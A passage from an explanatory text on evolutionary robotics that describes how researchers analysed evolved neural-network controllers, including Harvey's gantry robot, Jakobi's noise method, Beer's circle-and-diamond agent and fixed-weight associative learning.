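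They also extended the method to agents that compare two numbers, and found units whose response rises or falls steadily with the size of a number. They present this result as a contribution to the debate about how brains encode numbers. It shows that such a code is sufficient for an agent to compare numbers, but not that animals use it.

In a CTRNN, an experimenter can stimulate a neuron by adding to its external input I for a chosen time. This can reveal influence that a single lesion does not. If either of two neurons can lower the foot, removing one has no effect, but driving either one while both are silent brings the foot down. The experimenter can also use graded, brief stimulation to find out how much influence a neuron has and when in a movement it has it.

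The effect of stimulating a neuron depends on its state at that moment. An extra input of 2 raises the output from 0.27 to 0.73 if the state, measured from the bias, is −1, but only from 0.007 to 0.047 if it is −5. An experimenter who stimulated the neuron only in the second condition might wrongly conclude that it has no influence. Raising the input until something happens can drive the network into states that it never reaches by itself. The resulting behaviour shows what the neuron can cause, which may differ from what it does in a normal trial. Keeping the stimulated output within the range recorded during normal behaviour reduces this risk, but an ordinary output at an unusual moment can still produce a combination of states that the agent would never reach.

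## Finding which visual cue a controller uses

Lesions and stimulation can show which neurons matter for a behaviour, but not which visual cue the agent responds to. A robot evolved to approach triangles can succeed by using any visual difference that separates them from the other targets during evolution, and evolved controllers often use a simpler cue than the experimenter had in mind. An analyst who is wrong about the cue will look for the wrong thing in the network, so it is better to identify the cue first, by changing what the agent sees and recording what it does.

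### A robot hung from a gantry

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved visual behaviour on a physical robot because realistic simulations of vision were hard to build and slow to run. The robot was a 15 cm wide cylinder hung from an overhead frame, or gantry. The network sent commands to two imaginary wheels, and a computer converted them into movements of the frame. A camera pointed down at a tilted mirror, which turned to match the robot's heading. The apparatus could run for long periods without supervision, and testing each generation of 30 controllers took about an hour and a half.

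The network received only three numbers from the camera image, each the average brightness of a circular patch on a scale from 0 to 15. A separate genetic string set the size and position of each patch in the field of view.

The first task was to approach a wide sheet of white paper on a dark wall, and the next was to approach a strip only 22 cm wide. The best controller for the narrow strip used two of its three patches. The robot turned on the spot when both were dark and drove straight ahead when the first was bright, so it turned until the strip came into the first patch and then drove towards it. The turning came from two feedback loops driven by noise from a touch-sensor unit, which was idle because a software error had switched off the touch sensors.

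This mechanism doesn't depend on the target's shape, and in tests the robot also approached smaller targets and targets of other shapes. It also followed a white cylinder that the experimenters pushed around the arena. When the second patch was moderately bright and the first was dark, the robot turned in a wider circle, which made its pursuit surprisingly smooth. Other controllers relied on features of the room besides the target. From new starting positions, or with a moving target, they tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls, a weakness that had not been apparent from their evolutionary scores.

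### The sloping edge of a triangle

For the next task, Harvey and colleagues fixed two white targets to one wall. One was a rectangle 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, and the other was an isosceles triangle with the same base and height. The score rewarded closeness to the triangle and penalised closeness to the rectangle. They continued evolving the population that had learned to find the narrow strip, and after about 15 generations the best robots reached the triangle from all four starting positions.

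As with the arena robot, the researchers explained the best controller by first setting aside the inactive parts of its network. The rest again used only two patches:

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | Turns |
| Bright | Dark | Turns |
| Bright | Bright | Turns |
| Dark | Bright | Drives straight |

Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, summarise this as the robot driving straight when the two inputs differ and turning otherwise. They call the summary crude, and the second row shows that the difference must also be in the right direction.

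As the robot turns, its patches sweep along the wall until patch 2 is on white paper and patch 1 is still on the dark wall. The robot then drives forward. An edge of the rectangle often produces the same pattern, so the robot may start towards the wrong target. As it approaches, the rectangle grows in its view until both patches are bright, and the robot turns away towards the triangle. The triangle also grows until it reaches patch 1. But the triangle's side leans about 20° from the vertical, and the patches are positioned so that a slight turn makes patch 1 dark again while patch 2 stays bright. The robot therefore continues towards the triangle. It tells the shapes apart by following one edge during the approach and doesn't need to detect three corners or three sides.

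This explanation comes from tracing signals through the network. The behavioural tests covered many starting positions and different placements of the two targets, but neither paper describes a test with altered shapes. Such a test would be useful because the triangle has half the rectangle's white area, so a robot that preferred the smaller bright region could have passed the same trials. If the edge explanation is right, a rectangle with half the area should not attract the robot. A right-angled triangle should attract it when the sloping side is the one the robot follows, but the mirror image should not, because that side would be vertical.

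The controllers also depended on the lighting. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) reports that they were about 80% reliable under certain lighting and failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day. Jakobi tried to prevent this by controlling which cues evolution could use. He evolved new controllers in a simulation where pixels showing white paper had values of 14 or 15, those showing dark walls had values from 0 to 13, and those showing the floor or ceiling could have any value. Within these ranges, values varied randomly over time in some trials, changed with the robot's heading in others, and stayed constant in the rest. A controller that relied on a shadow or a bright piece of floor would fail in some of these trials, so it could not score well consistently.

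Jakobi transferred one of the resulting controllers, which had 47 neurons and eight single-pixel inputs, to the gantry robot and tested it under lamps that flashed at different rates. The robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. It turned clockwise until it saw the triangle, then drove towards it, correcting its course. It turned faster while the square was in view, so it was responding to the square too. Jakobi's method rules out lighting as the cue, but not area or the slope of an edge, which still distinguished the two targets. His analysis describes the robot's behaviour but doesn't trace it to neurons.

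### Circles, diamonds and width

To identify a cue, an analyst can vary one feature at a time, put features in conflict, switch objects partway through a trial, and present objects unlike any used during evolution. Researchers have used all four kinds of test on Beer's circle-and-diamond task.

The agent is a circle 30 units wide that moves left and right along the floor as a single object falls towards it. The agent sees along seven rays spread over 30°. When the object crosses a ray, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input, which is stronger when the object is closer. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The left and right halves of the network mirror each other. The agent scores well by ending up close to circles and far from diamonds.

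The circles are 30 units across, and the diamonds, with sides of length 30, are about 42.4 units from corner to corner. The two are hard to tell apart in a single view from a distance. If the rays are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are nearly 9 units apart at a distance of 100, and the diamond extends only 6.2 units beyond the circle on each side. The best agent solves this by moving. It centres the object in its view, scans back and forth across it, and then either settles underneath or moves away. It averaged 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

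Beer first measured a labelling curve by recording how well the agent caught each of a series of shapes over 1,000 trials. The shapes changed gradually from a circle at α = 0 to a diamond at α = 1. The agent caught shapes near the circle end and avoided most of the others, with a fairly sharp boundary near α = 0.3. Catching also peaked unexpectedly near α = 0.85, which only an analysis of the agent's dynamics can explain.

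Beer also plotted how much catching differed between shapes 0.1 apart on this scale. The difference was greatest near the boundary. He took this as evidence of categorical perception, in which an observer distinguishes stimuli better when they belong to different categories. But the plot adds little independent evidence because it uses the same catching scores as the labelling curve, whereas experiments on people usually measure discrimination with a separate task.

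The labelling curve shows where the agent's response changes, but not which feature causes the change. The diamond is wider than the circle, has corners, and extends further down towards the agent. Beer therefore tested the agent on circles with every combination of the diamond's three visible corners:

| Corners added to the circle | Width | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only the bottom one | 30 | Catches |
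| One side corner, with or without the bottom one | 36.2 | Avoids |
| Both side corners, with or without the bottom one | 42.4 | Avoids |

The bottom corner made very little difference, so a corner alone does not make the agent avoid an object. However, a side corner makes the object both wider and more pointed at the side, and this test cannot separate the two effects. Beer then varied the width of horizontal lines, wedges, ellipses, diamonds and the intermediate shapes. For every shape, the response changed at a width of about 33.1 (standard deviation 0.6).

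The width of the intermediate shapes is 30 + 12.4α, so the boundary near α = 0.3 corresponds to a width of about 33.7, close to the average boundary width across all the shapes. The unexpected peak also depends on width. Its position at α = 0.85 corresponds to a width of 40.5, close to the average of 40.3 across the different shapes. Width therefore accounts for most of the agent's mistakes on near-diamonds as well as its correct responses. However, the boundary shifted slightly and consistently with the type of shape, and Beer concluded that the agent is also somewhat sensitive to how far an object extends towards it.

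### Setting cues against each other

For *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a student paper at MIT, Paul Fitzpatrick rebuilt the task from Beer's earlier description and evolved his own agents. Their outermost rays pointed 30° to either side of the vertical, so their field of view was twice as wide as in Beer's 2003 paper. According to Fitzpatrick, Beer had speculated that the agents distinguished smooth objects from pointed ones.

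Fitzpatrick tested whether his agents used shape or width by making the two conflict. He gave one of his agents a circle as wide as a diamond (42.4 units), and the agent avoided it. When he shrank a diamond to a width of 30, the agent caught it. All the agents he evolved for the original task relied on width in some way. He guessed that Beer's agent, which Beer had not yet analysed, did too, but cautioned that it might have evolved a different strategy. Beer's later tests supported the guess.

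The next question was how the agent uses its seven rays to measure width. Blinding one sensor at a time gave results that were hard to interpret, because the agent also needed its sensors to find the object and stay underneath it. Fitzpatrick instead let one sensor respond as if the object were a diamond while the other six responded to a circle, or the reverse. This changed the sensor's signal only when the two shapes would have produced different readings. In the agent he analysed in detail, only two of the seven sensors had a significant effect on the choice. These were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of centre when the object started on the right, and the mirror-image pair when it started on the left.

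As a diamond crossed the agent's view, the active periods of these two sensors overlapped. With a circle, there was a gap between them. A simplified calculation shows how the gap measures width. If an object of width W moves across the view at speed v, and the two rays are a distance s apart at its height, the gap lasts roughly

$$g = \frac{s - W}{v}$$

A negative value means the object is wide enough to touch both rays at once. The rays spread apart with distance, so s depends on how far away the object is, and the agent has to measure it at about the same distance each time. Fitzpatrick notes that the measurement can tolerate some error because the circle and diamond differ so much in width.

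He then artificially lengthened or shortened the gap and could produce any response from full attraction to full avoidance. When he reduced the sensors to on or off, removing all information about distance, the agent still chose correctly and was only slightly less efficient at catching. These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation between gap and behaviour, because they changed the proposed cue without changing the object.

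### Switching the object as it falls

To find out when an agent uses a cue, an experimenter can swap a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments in the fall. If the agent still responds to the first object, it had already committed to that response before the switch.

Fitzpatrick's agent had a single period in which it was sensitive to a switch in the object's shape. If the switch came early enough, the agent responded to the new shape, but after a certain point it kept its original response even with the new object in full view. Beer's agent had several such periods. While it was first centring a circle, a switch to a diamond made it avoid the object. During its first scan it was mostly committed to catching, but in later scans it was uncommitted again, except when it reversed direction. Its commitment became stable only near the end of its movement. Beer concluded that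 the agent repeatedly makes and unmakes its decision, so it makes little sense to look for a decision that comes before the behaviour.

Beer introduces that conclusion with the words "taken at face value", and some caution is reasonable. A switch also suddenly changes the object's width by 12.4 units, which never happens in a normal trial. The agent may be responding to this sudden change as well as to what it had already detected. An experimenter could check this by changing the object's shape gradually, or by switching to another object of the same width.

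Fitzpatrick used the timing to guide his study of the neurons. Recordings alone had helped little, because the activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width. The most striking differences came late in the trial and resulted from the agent's distance from the object. He therefore gave each interneuron a brief disturbance, or "kick", at different times. Kicks to three of the five had little effect at any time. The other two were sensitive only between about steps 50 and 100 of a 300-step trial, close to the period found by switching objects. A kick to either one during that period could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. A different pair of neurons was sensitive when the object was on the other side.

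### Testing outside the evolved range

An agent may follow a simple rule for the objects it evolved with and respond quite differently to others. Fitzpatrick's agent caught objects with widths of about 20 to 30 and avoided both wider and narrower ones. A narrower object leaves a longer gap between the two sensor signals, so the agent may be responding to a gap of a particular length rather than avoiding anything above a certain width. Tests limited to widths between 30 and 42.4 would not have shown that it avoids narrower objects.

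Distance can also change the response. Beer held objects at fixed heights and let the agent react for as long as necessary. At a distance of 75, the agent centred itself under a circle and moved away from a diamond. At 50, it did the opposite. This reversal does no harm in normal trials because the agent has caught or avoided the object before it gets that close. But it means the agent has no fixed response to width, even though width is the main difference it uses. An analyst who tested only the nearer distance would have concluded that the agent prefers diamonds.

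Failures on familiar objects can also be informative. Beer's agent cannot avoid catching a diamond that starts exactly above it, because the object, body and network are then all symmetrical and nothing can move the agent to one side. It also does badly on circles at two ranges of starting positions between those used in evolution. Testing new objects from only the original 24 starting positions would not have revealed these failures.

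### Removing the width cue

Identifying the cue lets the experimenter remove it and see whether evolution finds another. Fitzpatrick tried evolving agents with circles and diamonds of equal width, hoping to force them to distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones, but had limited success. The best agent eventually turned towards circles and away from diamonds. Its strategy, which was not very robust, was to reach a particular distance from the object at a particular time, then drift closer or further away according to small differences in its sensor readings.

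Fitzpatrick was more successful when the two kinds of object had the same shape but moved differently. He evolved an agent to catch circles that fell straight down and avoid circles that wriggled as they fell. The agent approached each circle and waited until the circle was low enough for any wriggling to be easy to detect.

Giving the circle and diamond equal widths removes one shortcut, but the shapes still differ in area and in how far their edges are from the agent. Fitzpatrick thought it would be better to vary the sizes of both shapes during evolution, so that an agent could not succeed by relying on one width or distance. He found that this made the problem too hard for his computing resources and methods.

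## Explaining how an evolved agent tells circles from diamonds

A diamond in Beer's task is only 12.4 units wider than a circle, and the agent has to respond to that difference with opposite movements. Beer worked out how one agent does this. It was the best from 14 evolutionary runs, seven of which averaged above 90%, and it emerged after 80 generations. Beer analysed the whole coupled system first, then the agent's response to an object held still, and finally the neurons.

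### Sixteen variables and no attractor

Two variables give the object's position from the agent's point of view. One is x, the object's distance to the right of the agent's midline (negative if it is on the left), and the other is y, its height above the agent. They change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 5\,(o_{13}-o_{14}), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -3$$

where o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the outputs of the two motor neurons. These outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the object can move at most 5 units sideways across the agent's view for every 3 that it falls. It moves right across the view when the agent itself moves left. The 14 neurons bring the total to 16 variables.

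A ray's input starts or stops abruptly when the object's edge crosses the ray. These jumps divide the possible object positions into cells within which the equations are smooth. A wider object touches more rays from the same position, so the boundaries between cells move as the object widens.

Because y always decreases, the coupled system has no equilibrium, limit cycle or other attractor, so Beer plotted the trajectories from the 24 starting positions and examined their arrangement. The trajectories start along a line from 50 units left of the agent to 50 units right. For the agent to score highly, evolution had to shape the dynamics so that they converge towards x = 0 by the end of the fall for circles and spread out for diamonds.

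A 16-dimensional space can't be drawn directly, so Beer tried various projections. The clearest used x, y and the output of interneuron 9, which combines one variable from the environment, one from the body and one from the network. He numbers the sensory neurons 1 to 7, the interneurons 8 to 12 and the motor neurons 13 and 14.

### Two bundles of trajectories

When the object is a circle, the trajectories form two bundles, one for circles that start on the left and one for circles that start on the right. On each side, however, the trajectory nearest the centre joins the opposite bundle. As the agent scans, each bundle swings back and forth across the midline, and the two wind round each other. Where they cross, the circle is in the same place in both bundles but moving in opposite directions, and the network is in different states. For example, interneuron 9's activity peaks in the bundle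 moving right, so that bundle passes over the other in Beer's plot.

The bundles cross three times in this way. At the fourth meeting they merge, and all the trajectories then follow the path of an object dropped exactly above the agent. The left and right halves of the network are in identical states on that path, so the motor neurons cancel each other out and the agent stays under the object and catches it. Two paths that meet in a three-dimensional plot may still be far apart in the other 13 dimensions, so Beer checked further projections and found that the bundles do come together.

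As the object widens, the bundles keep their basic shape, but the same swings occur earlier, while the object is higher. Beer calls this unwinding. More and more trajectories miss the fourth meeting and move away from the midline, and the agent avoids the object. By α = 0.5, halfway from circle to diamond, the bundles don't collide at all. At α = 0.8 they start to collide at what used to be their third crossing, and the agent catches some of these objects, which is the unexpected peak near 0.85. At α = 1, the full diamond, the bundles have unwound past that point, so they cross twice and then separate.

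Two crossings remain, so further widening should produce two more collisions. Beer predicted that the agent would catch some diamonds even wider than the ones it had evolved to avoid. He then tested diamonds with widths from 30 to 100:

| Width of object | Where the bundles collide | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to about 33 | Fourth meeting | Usually catches |
| Around 40 | Third crossing | Catches more often than at neighbouring widths |
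| About 47.7 to 54.5 | Second crossing | Short peak in catching |
| From about 59 | First crossing | Catching increases slowly |

This prediction was risky because nothing in the scoring favoured catching a very wide diamond, and the width tests suggested that the agent simply avoids anything wider than about 33. Beer nevertheless calls this part of the analysis mainly descriptive. It shows that the bundles unwind but not why.

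### Holding the object still

To find the cause, Beer separated the agent from its environment with a frozen-input analysis. He fixed an object at one position in the agent's view and calculated where the network would settle. With constant input, this network has only equilibria and no rhythms. Each equilibrium has 14 coordinates, one for each neuron, but only the two motor outputs affect movement. Beer therefore reduced each equilibrium to one number, the sideways velocity it would produce, and plotted it at the object's position. The resulting steady-state velocity field shows how the agent would eventually move in response to an object fixed at each point in its view.

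The map has four kinds of region:

| Region | What happens if the object stays there |
|---|---|
| Centring | The agent moves so as to bring the object towards its midline |
| Avoidance | The agent moves so as to take the object further from its midline |
| No-motion | The agent stops |
| Multistable | The final velocity depends on the network's state when the object arrives |

Many of the borders are straight lines that fan out from the agent. Along each of them, an edge of the object just touches a ray.

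When the object is a circle, every trajectory starts in a centring region. The object moves towards the midline, gathers speed, overshoots and enters the centring region on the other side, which turns it back. This happens three times. On the fourth approach, the object passes briefly through an avoidance region and then enters a no-motion region around the midline, where the agent stops.

The upper part of the diamond's field resembles the circle's, so the agent begins similarly. Lower down, the diamond's avoidance regions near the midline are larger and reach higher. As a result, when the object is about to turn back for the second time, a circle is still in a centring region and returns to the midline, but a diamond passes through the top of an avoidance region, pauses and continues outwards. A centring region then pushes the diamond back towards the midline once more before the large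 avoidance region drives it away for good.

Wider objects therefore unwind the bundles because their avoidance regions reach higher and push the trajectories outwards earlier in the fall.

The fields also explain the odd results of switching objects partway through a trial. A switch replaces one velocity field with the other but leaves the object's position and the network's state unchanged. Whether the agent then catches the new object depends on where the object is and which way it is moving, so switching a few moments later can have the opposite effect.

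Both fields also have avoidance regions at their outer edges. Beer therefore predicted that the agent would avoid any object starting far enough to one side, even a circle, and trials with such objects confirmed the prediction.

### Why the agent scans

If the network settled instantly, the object would drift to the midline and stop there. The agent scans because its neurons take time to respond. When the object reaches the midline, the network is still producing the velocity that suited an earlier position. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia", and a simplified model shows how apt the name is. Suppose that the settled velocity in a centring region is −kx, so that it always points to the midline, and that the actual velocity v approaches this value with time constant τ:

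$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = -v - kx, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = v$$

Combining the two equations gives

$$\tau\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + \frac{dx}{dt} + kx = 0$$

This is the equation for a mass on a spring with friction, and τ takes the place of the mass. If 4kτ is 1 or less, an object that starts at rest reaches the midline without overshooting. If 4kτ is greater than 1, the object swings from side to side, and the size of each overshoot relative to the one before is

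$$e^{-\pi/\sqrt{4k\tau-1}}$$

With kτ = 1, each overshoot is 16% as large as the last, and with kτ = 4 it is 44% as large. These figures don't describe Beer's agent, because the real field isn't linear in x and changes as the object falls. But they suggest that if the neurons respond faster, the scans should shrink and a strategy that depends on scanning should fail. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, the agent became much worse at discriminating.

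### Why some objects stop and others pass through

Successful catches and some avoidances both take the object through the no-motion region, so the velocity field alone cannot explain the outcome. Beer compared four trials in detail: a circle the agent caught, a circle it wrongly avoided, a diamond it avoided and a diamond it wrongly caught. In all four, the object entered the region moving left, and the network's state was approaching an equilibrium at which the agent would have stopped if the object had stayed in the region long enough.

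The trials differed in how far the network's state was from the equilibrium and how long it had to get there. With the caught circle, the network made a small correction that moved the object slightly to the right, and then reached the equilibrium. With the avoided circle, it started from a different state and made a much larger correction, which carried the object back out of the region before the network could settle. The avoided diamond crossed the region so quickly that the network's state hardly changed. With the caught diamond, the network moved to the equilibrium even more directly than with the caught circle.

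These mistakes occur at starting positions that delay the agent's scan. In the two ranges where the agent misses circles, the circle therefore passes through more of the avoidance region and leaves the no-motion region again. When a diamond starts almost directly overhead, the first scan is also late, and the agent stops beneath it.

Beer plotted the four trials as velocity against the second principal component of the network's activity, because the trajectories overlapped more when he used the first. The plot therefore shows that the network's states differ between trials, but not which neurons are responsible.

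### Calculating where the peaks begin

The geometry of the rays also lets Beer predict the widths at which the agent should start catching objects. The top of the no-motion region is the height at which an object on the midline first touches the middle five rays. If the seven rays fan out evenly from one point across 30°, the outer two of those five lean 10° from the vertical. An object of width w then touches them at heights below

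$$y_{\text{top}} = \frac{w}{2\tan 10^\circ} \approx 2.84\,w$$

The region therefore begins at a height of about 85 for an object 30 units wide and about 120 for a diamond. As the object widens, the top of the region rises past each earlier midline crossing in turn.

Entering the region is not enough, because the object must also stay in it while the network settles. For objects of width 30, Beer found that the fourth crossing occurs on average 13.6 units below the top of the region. He assumed that the other crossings need the same margin. If a crossing occurs at height Y, the corresponding peak should then begin at a width of about

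$$w = \frac{Y + 13.6}{2.84}$$

Beer reports that the predicted widths are fairly accurate. Working backwards from the observed starting widths of 47.7 and 59 gives crossings at heights of about 122 and 154. He took the margin of 13.6 from the original peak, so that peak doesn't count as a prediction, and he already knew about the peak near 40. The two peaks for wider diamonds are therefore the strongest test.

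The field also shows why the peaks end. As the object widens further, the avoidance regions beside the no-motion region grow until they push the object aside before it can enter. The last peak doesn't end this way, because for very wide objects a second no-motion region lower down becomes so large that no trajectory can get round it.

### Tracing the velocity field to neurons

Beer next asked which connections produce these regions. The sensory neurons and interneurons are off unless something excites them. Four interneurons are mainly responsible, in two mirror-image pairs, 8 with 12 and 9 with 11. Each inhibits the motor neuron on its own side and excites the one on the other side. When active, 8 and 9 therefore shift the object to the right in the agent's view, while 11 and 12 shift it to the left.

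Sensory inhibition creates the no-motion region. When an object touches the middle five rays or all seven, the sensory neurons inhibit each of the four interneurons more strongly than they excite it, so all four switch off. The two motor neurons then have equal outputs, because the network's symmetry gives them the same bias, and the agent stops. The region therefore extends to both sides of the midline, so the agent can stop without centring the object exactly.

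The multistable regions come from mutual inhibition. If two interneurons inhibit each other and both receive some excitation, whichever is already on can keep the other off. Mutual inhibition between interneurons 8 and 12 accounts for most of the central multistable region, and the pairs 8–11 and 9–12 produce the regions further out. Interneurons 8 and 12 also excite themselves, which makes their responses stronger than the sensory input alone would.

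To check this explanation, Beer rebuilt the circle's velocity field step by step. He calculated how each of the four interneurons responds to the sensory connections alone, added the connections between interneurons, worked out the velocity that each interneuron would produce through the motor neurons, and summed the results. The sum closely matched the real field. It cannot match exactly because the motor neurons' S-curves flatten out, so two inputs together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Beer did not repeat these steps for diamonds, but argued that the mechanisms are very similar and that the ray boundaries account for the differences in size and shape.

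Fitzpatrick had much more trouble with the neurons of his own agent. One interneuron's early activity differed slightly between circles and diamonds, and he found the cause extremely hard to trace because every sensory neuron feeds every interneuron and every interneuron feeds all the others. Beer's network is just as densely connected, but Beer already had a map with a no-motion region when he turned to the neurons. He could therefore ask which connections produce that region, which is a much narrower question than what each neuron's activity means.

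### Removing a neuron and cutting a connection

Interneuron 10, in the middle of the network, seemed likely to matter little. It has a high threshold and inhibits itself, and the sensory neurons either inhibit it strongly or excite it only weakly. Beer removed it and tested the agent on 1,000 trials:

| | Intact network | Without interneuron 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding diamonds | 99.38% | 99.18% |
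| Catching circles | 95.08% | 88.77% |

Beer concluded that he could leave this neuron out of the rest of the analysis. This is clearly justified for diamonds, but for circles the shortfall from a perfect score more than doubles, from 4.92 to 11.23 percentage points. He attributes the lower score to a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour, which he does not trace further. His explanation of catching is therefore incomplete for some circles that the intact agent handles well.

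The more impressive test concerns the moment when the agent stops beneath a circle. Interneuron 9 drives the object from left to right across the view. During most sweeps, interneuron 9 stays active until the object reaches the right half of the view, where sensory neurons 5, 6 and 7 inhibit it. On the final sweep, it switches off sooner because interneuron 12 becomes active as the object approaches the midline and inhibits it. Interneuron 12 also drives the motor neurons the opposite way, so the object stops moving across the view.

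If this is right, temporarily cutting the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9 should make the agent miss the circle. In trials where the circle started on the right, Beer cut the connection just as the circle entered the no-motion region on its final sweep. Interneuron 9 then stayed active for about as long as on earlier sweeps, and the circle passed through the region. The agent then avoided the circle with a movement much like its response to a diamond, one scan later than usual.

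This is much better evidence than a drop in score after a permanent lesion, because Beer named the connection and the moment in advance and the agent failed as he expected. A further control would be to cut other connections at the same moment. If many of those cuts also turned a catch into an avoidance, Beer's result would show only that the network is fragile at that stage. The cut left intact interneuron 12's direct connection to the motor neurons, so inhibiting interneuron 9 seems necessary for stopping but may not be sufficient.

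### How well the five tests are met

Beer's account is strongest at predicting new behaviour and the effects of interventions. It correctly predicted the extra peaks and the effect of cutting the connection, and these predictions came from different levels of the analysis. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark called the work a "tour de force" and a concrete sample of the understanding that this approach can realistically offer.

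The description of behaviour is also thorough, covering the agent's mistakes and its responses to objects it never met during evolution, but it didn't come from the equations. De Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, think it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, for anyone given only the dynamical account to see that all this complexity serves to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Their point supports Beer's choice to study behaviour before analysing the equations. He knew from behavioural tests that the agent scanned, that width mattered and that there was a second peak, so his later analysis had specific findings to explain. An analyst who started with the 16 equations would have had no reason to investigate those in particular.

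The account is strong in tracing the velocity field and the final catch of a circle to neurons. It is less detailed for diamonds and the earlier scans, and it leaves out interneuron 10. It is weakest on other solutions to the task because it covers only one agent. Fitzpatrick's agent also used width but did not waver as Beer's did, so at least some of the mechanism probably differs.

Beer also acknowledges that, even for this agent, it is "still quite impossible to fully visualize or characterize" the complete dynamics. He considers a complete characterisation usually unnecessary, because the agent visits only a tiny fraction of its state space during normal behaviour. The neighbourhood of the two bundles is the part that matters for categorising objects, and a few well-chosen projections are enough to show it. He adds that many quantitative methods don't require a picture, although he expects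 the field to need new tools for reducing the number of dimensions and for analysing a network whose input keeps changing.

The successful predictions suggest that he is right about this agent, but his argument depends on which trials count as normal. The circles that the agent misses start between the 24 training positions, so bundles drawn only from those positions would omit the failures. An experimenter who stimulates a neuron or introduces an unfamiliar object may also push the system into a part of state space that nobody has examined. The existing picture could be extended to the very wide diamonds because they happened to produce the same two bundles, further unwound.

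### Decisions and noise

Beer's paper was published with nine commentaries in the same issue, followed by his reply, "Arches and Stones in Cognitive Architecture", according to dblp's index *Adaptive Behaviour, Volume 11*. Several commentaries concern representation or whether the approach will scale up. *Decisions and noise*, by Di Paolo and Harvey, is about the scope of both the evolutionary method and the dynamical analysis.

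Beer's equations contain no noise, which matters for his account of decisions. In his model, the agent cannot avoid catching a diamond that starts exactly above it, because nothing breaks the symmetry. Even the slightest random difference between the two halves of the network would break it, and the agent would escape if that difference grew quickly enough while the diamond fell. Noise might therefore remove some failures that exist only because the model is perfectly symmetrical.

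Continuous noise might also create new errors. The agent catches a circle only if the network is in a suitable state when the object enters the no-motion region, and a small disturbance just before that could make the agent avoid the circle instead. Fitzpatrick reversed his agent's response with deliberate kicks, which provides some indirect evidence, but he did not test continuous noise.

The conclusion that the agent repeatedly makes and reverses its decision is the most vulnerable to noise. Some of the sharp changes in Beer's switching trials last only a moment, and random variation in the neurons could blur them or shift them from one trial to the next. An experimenter could repeat these trials with gradually increasing noise and average over many falls. Any wavering that remained would be a robust property of the agent, while any that vanished at very low noise would depend on the simulation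 being exactly repeatable.

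## Analysing controllers that must remember, learn or compare

Beer's circle-and-diamond agent has the falling object in front of it until the end of the fall, so it never has to act on something that has disappeared. In other tasks, the current sensor readings are not enough to determine the right action. Whether to eat a food may depend on what happened last time, and whether to catch an object may depend on the size of an earlier one. The analyst then has to find where the agent keeps a trace of the past. It could be in the attractor that the network occupies, in a neuron whose state is still changing slowly, in a connection weight if weights can change, or in the position of the body.

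### Checking that a task needs memory

Some tasks that seem to need memory can mostly be solved without it. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer studied an agent with nine distance-sensing rays that has to catch two falling circles, one after the other, as both drift sideways. The agent has to choose which one to follow first, and the other may leave its view in the meantime, so the task seems to require selective attention and short-term memory. Earlier work had suggested that ten interneurons were ideal. The best agent had ten and caught both circles in 99% of trials, but the best agent with only two interneurons managed 97%.

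To find out why so small a network could do so well, Goldenberg and colleagues sorted 100,000 random trials by what they demand of the agent. The categories overlap:

| Kind of trial | Share of all trials |
|---|---|
| The nearer circle lands first, and the other is then in view | 31% |
| The farther circle lands first | 48% |
| The second circle is out of view when the agent catches the first | 39% |
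| One circle overtakes the other at a moment when the agent cannot see both | 0.099% |

The first kind of trial needs only immediate reactions. In 78% of trials of the third kind, an agent can succeed without remembering where the second circle was if it keeps moving in the same direction after the first catch until the second circle appears. This simple rule fails in only 8.4% of all trials, so even a catch rate of 90% is poor evidence that an agent remembers the second circle. One agent with four interneurons behaved much as if it followed this rule. It caught both circles in 97% of the trials where the rule works and in 46% of those where it had to turn back.

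The best agent caught both circles in only 20% of the rarest kind of trial. It seems to follow the nearer circle whenever it cannot see both, but in these trials it also needs to take the circles' speeds into account. Goldenberg and colleagues estimated that an agent would meet fewer than 0.27 such trials, on average, in a whole evolutionary run. Adding one early in evolution raised the average score on these trials, although the researchers had time for only four runs per network size.

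They did not explain how the two-interneuron agent works, but their classification shows that the trials to record are those in which the agent has to turn back for a circle it cannot see, because memory and the simple rule lead to different movements only in those trials.

### Learning with fixed weights

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, tested whether a CTRNN with fixed weights could learn, although most people who model learning assume that it consists of changes in connection weights. They based the task on experiments in which sea slugs learn that a food is inedible. The agent smells one of two foods and opens or closes its mouth. In environment A only the first food is edible, and in environment B only the second. After a delay, a reward signal indicates whether the agent acted correctly, and refusing inedible food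 counts as correct. The environment can change without warning, so the agent is bound to make a mistake when it first meets a food after a change.

Phattanasri and colleagues also analysed the task first. An agent that always eats, always responds to a given smell in the same way, or repeats whichever action last earned a reward can score at most 50% on fully random sequences. But if the trials are poorly mixed, such agents can score higher and take over the population before learning evolves. The researchers therefore gave every agent all possible sequences of smells, starting with two trials per sequence and working up to eight.

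A successful agent has to take smell, action and reward into account, which gives eight combinations, but it needs to carry only one bit of information from one trial to the next. If it already acts correctly for one of the two environments, it should carry on after a positive reward and switch after a negative one.

Eight of 12 evolutionary runs with six neurons succeeded. One or two neurons in the best of these networks were often saturated, so the researchers tried smaller networks. Seven of ten runs with four neurons succeeded, as did eight of ten with three. The best three-neuron circuit scored 99.97% on sequences of ten trials, which were longer than any used during its evolution.

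To explain this circuit, they used frozen-input analysis. There are only five inputs to consider if one treats the reward as simply positive or negative:

| Input held constant | Stable equilibria |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| First smell | 2 |
| Second smell | 1 |
| Positive reward | 2 |
| Negative reward | 1 |

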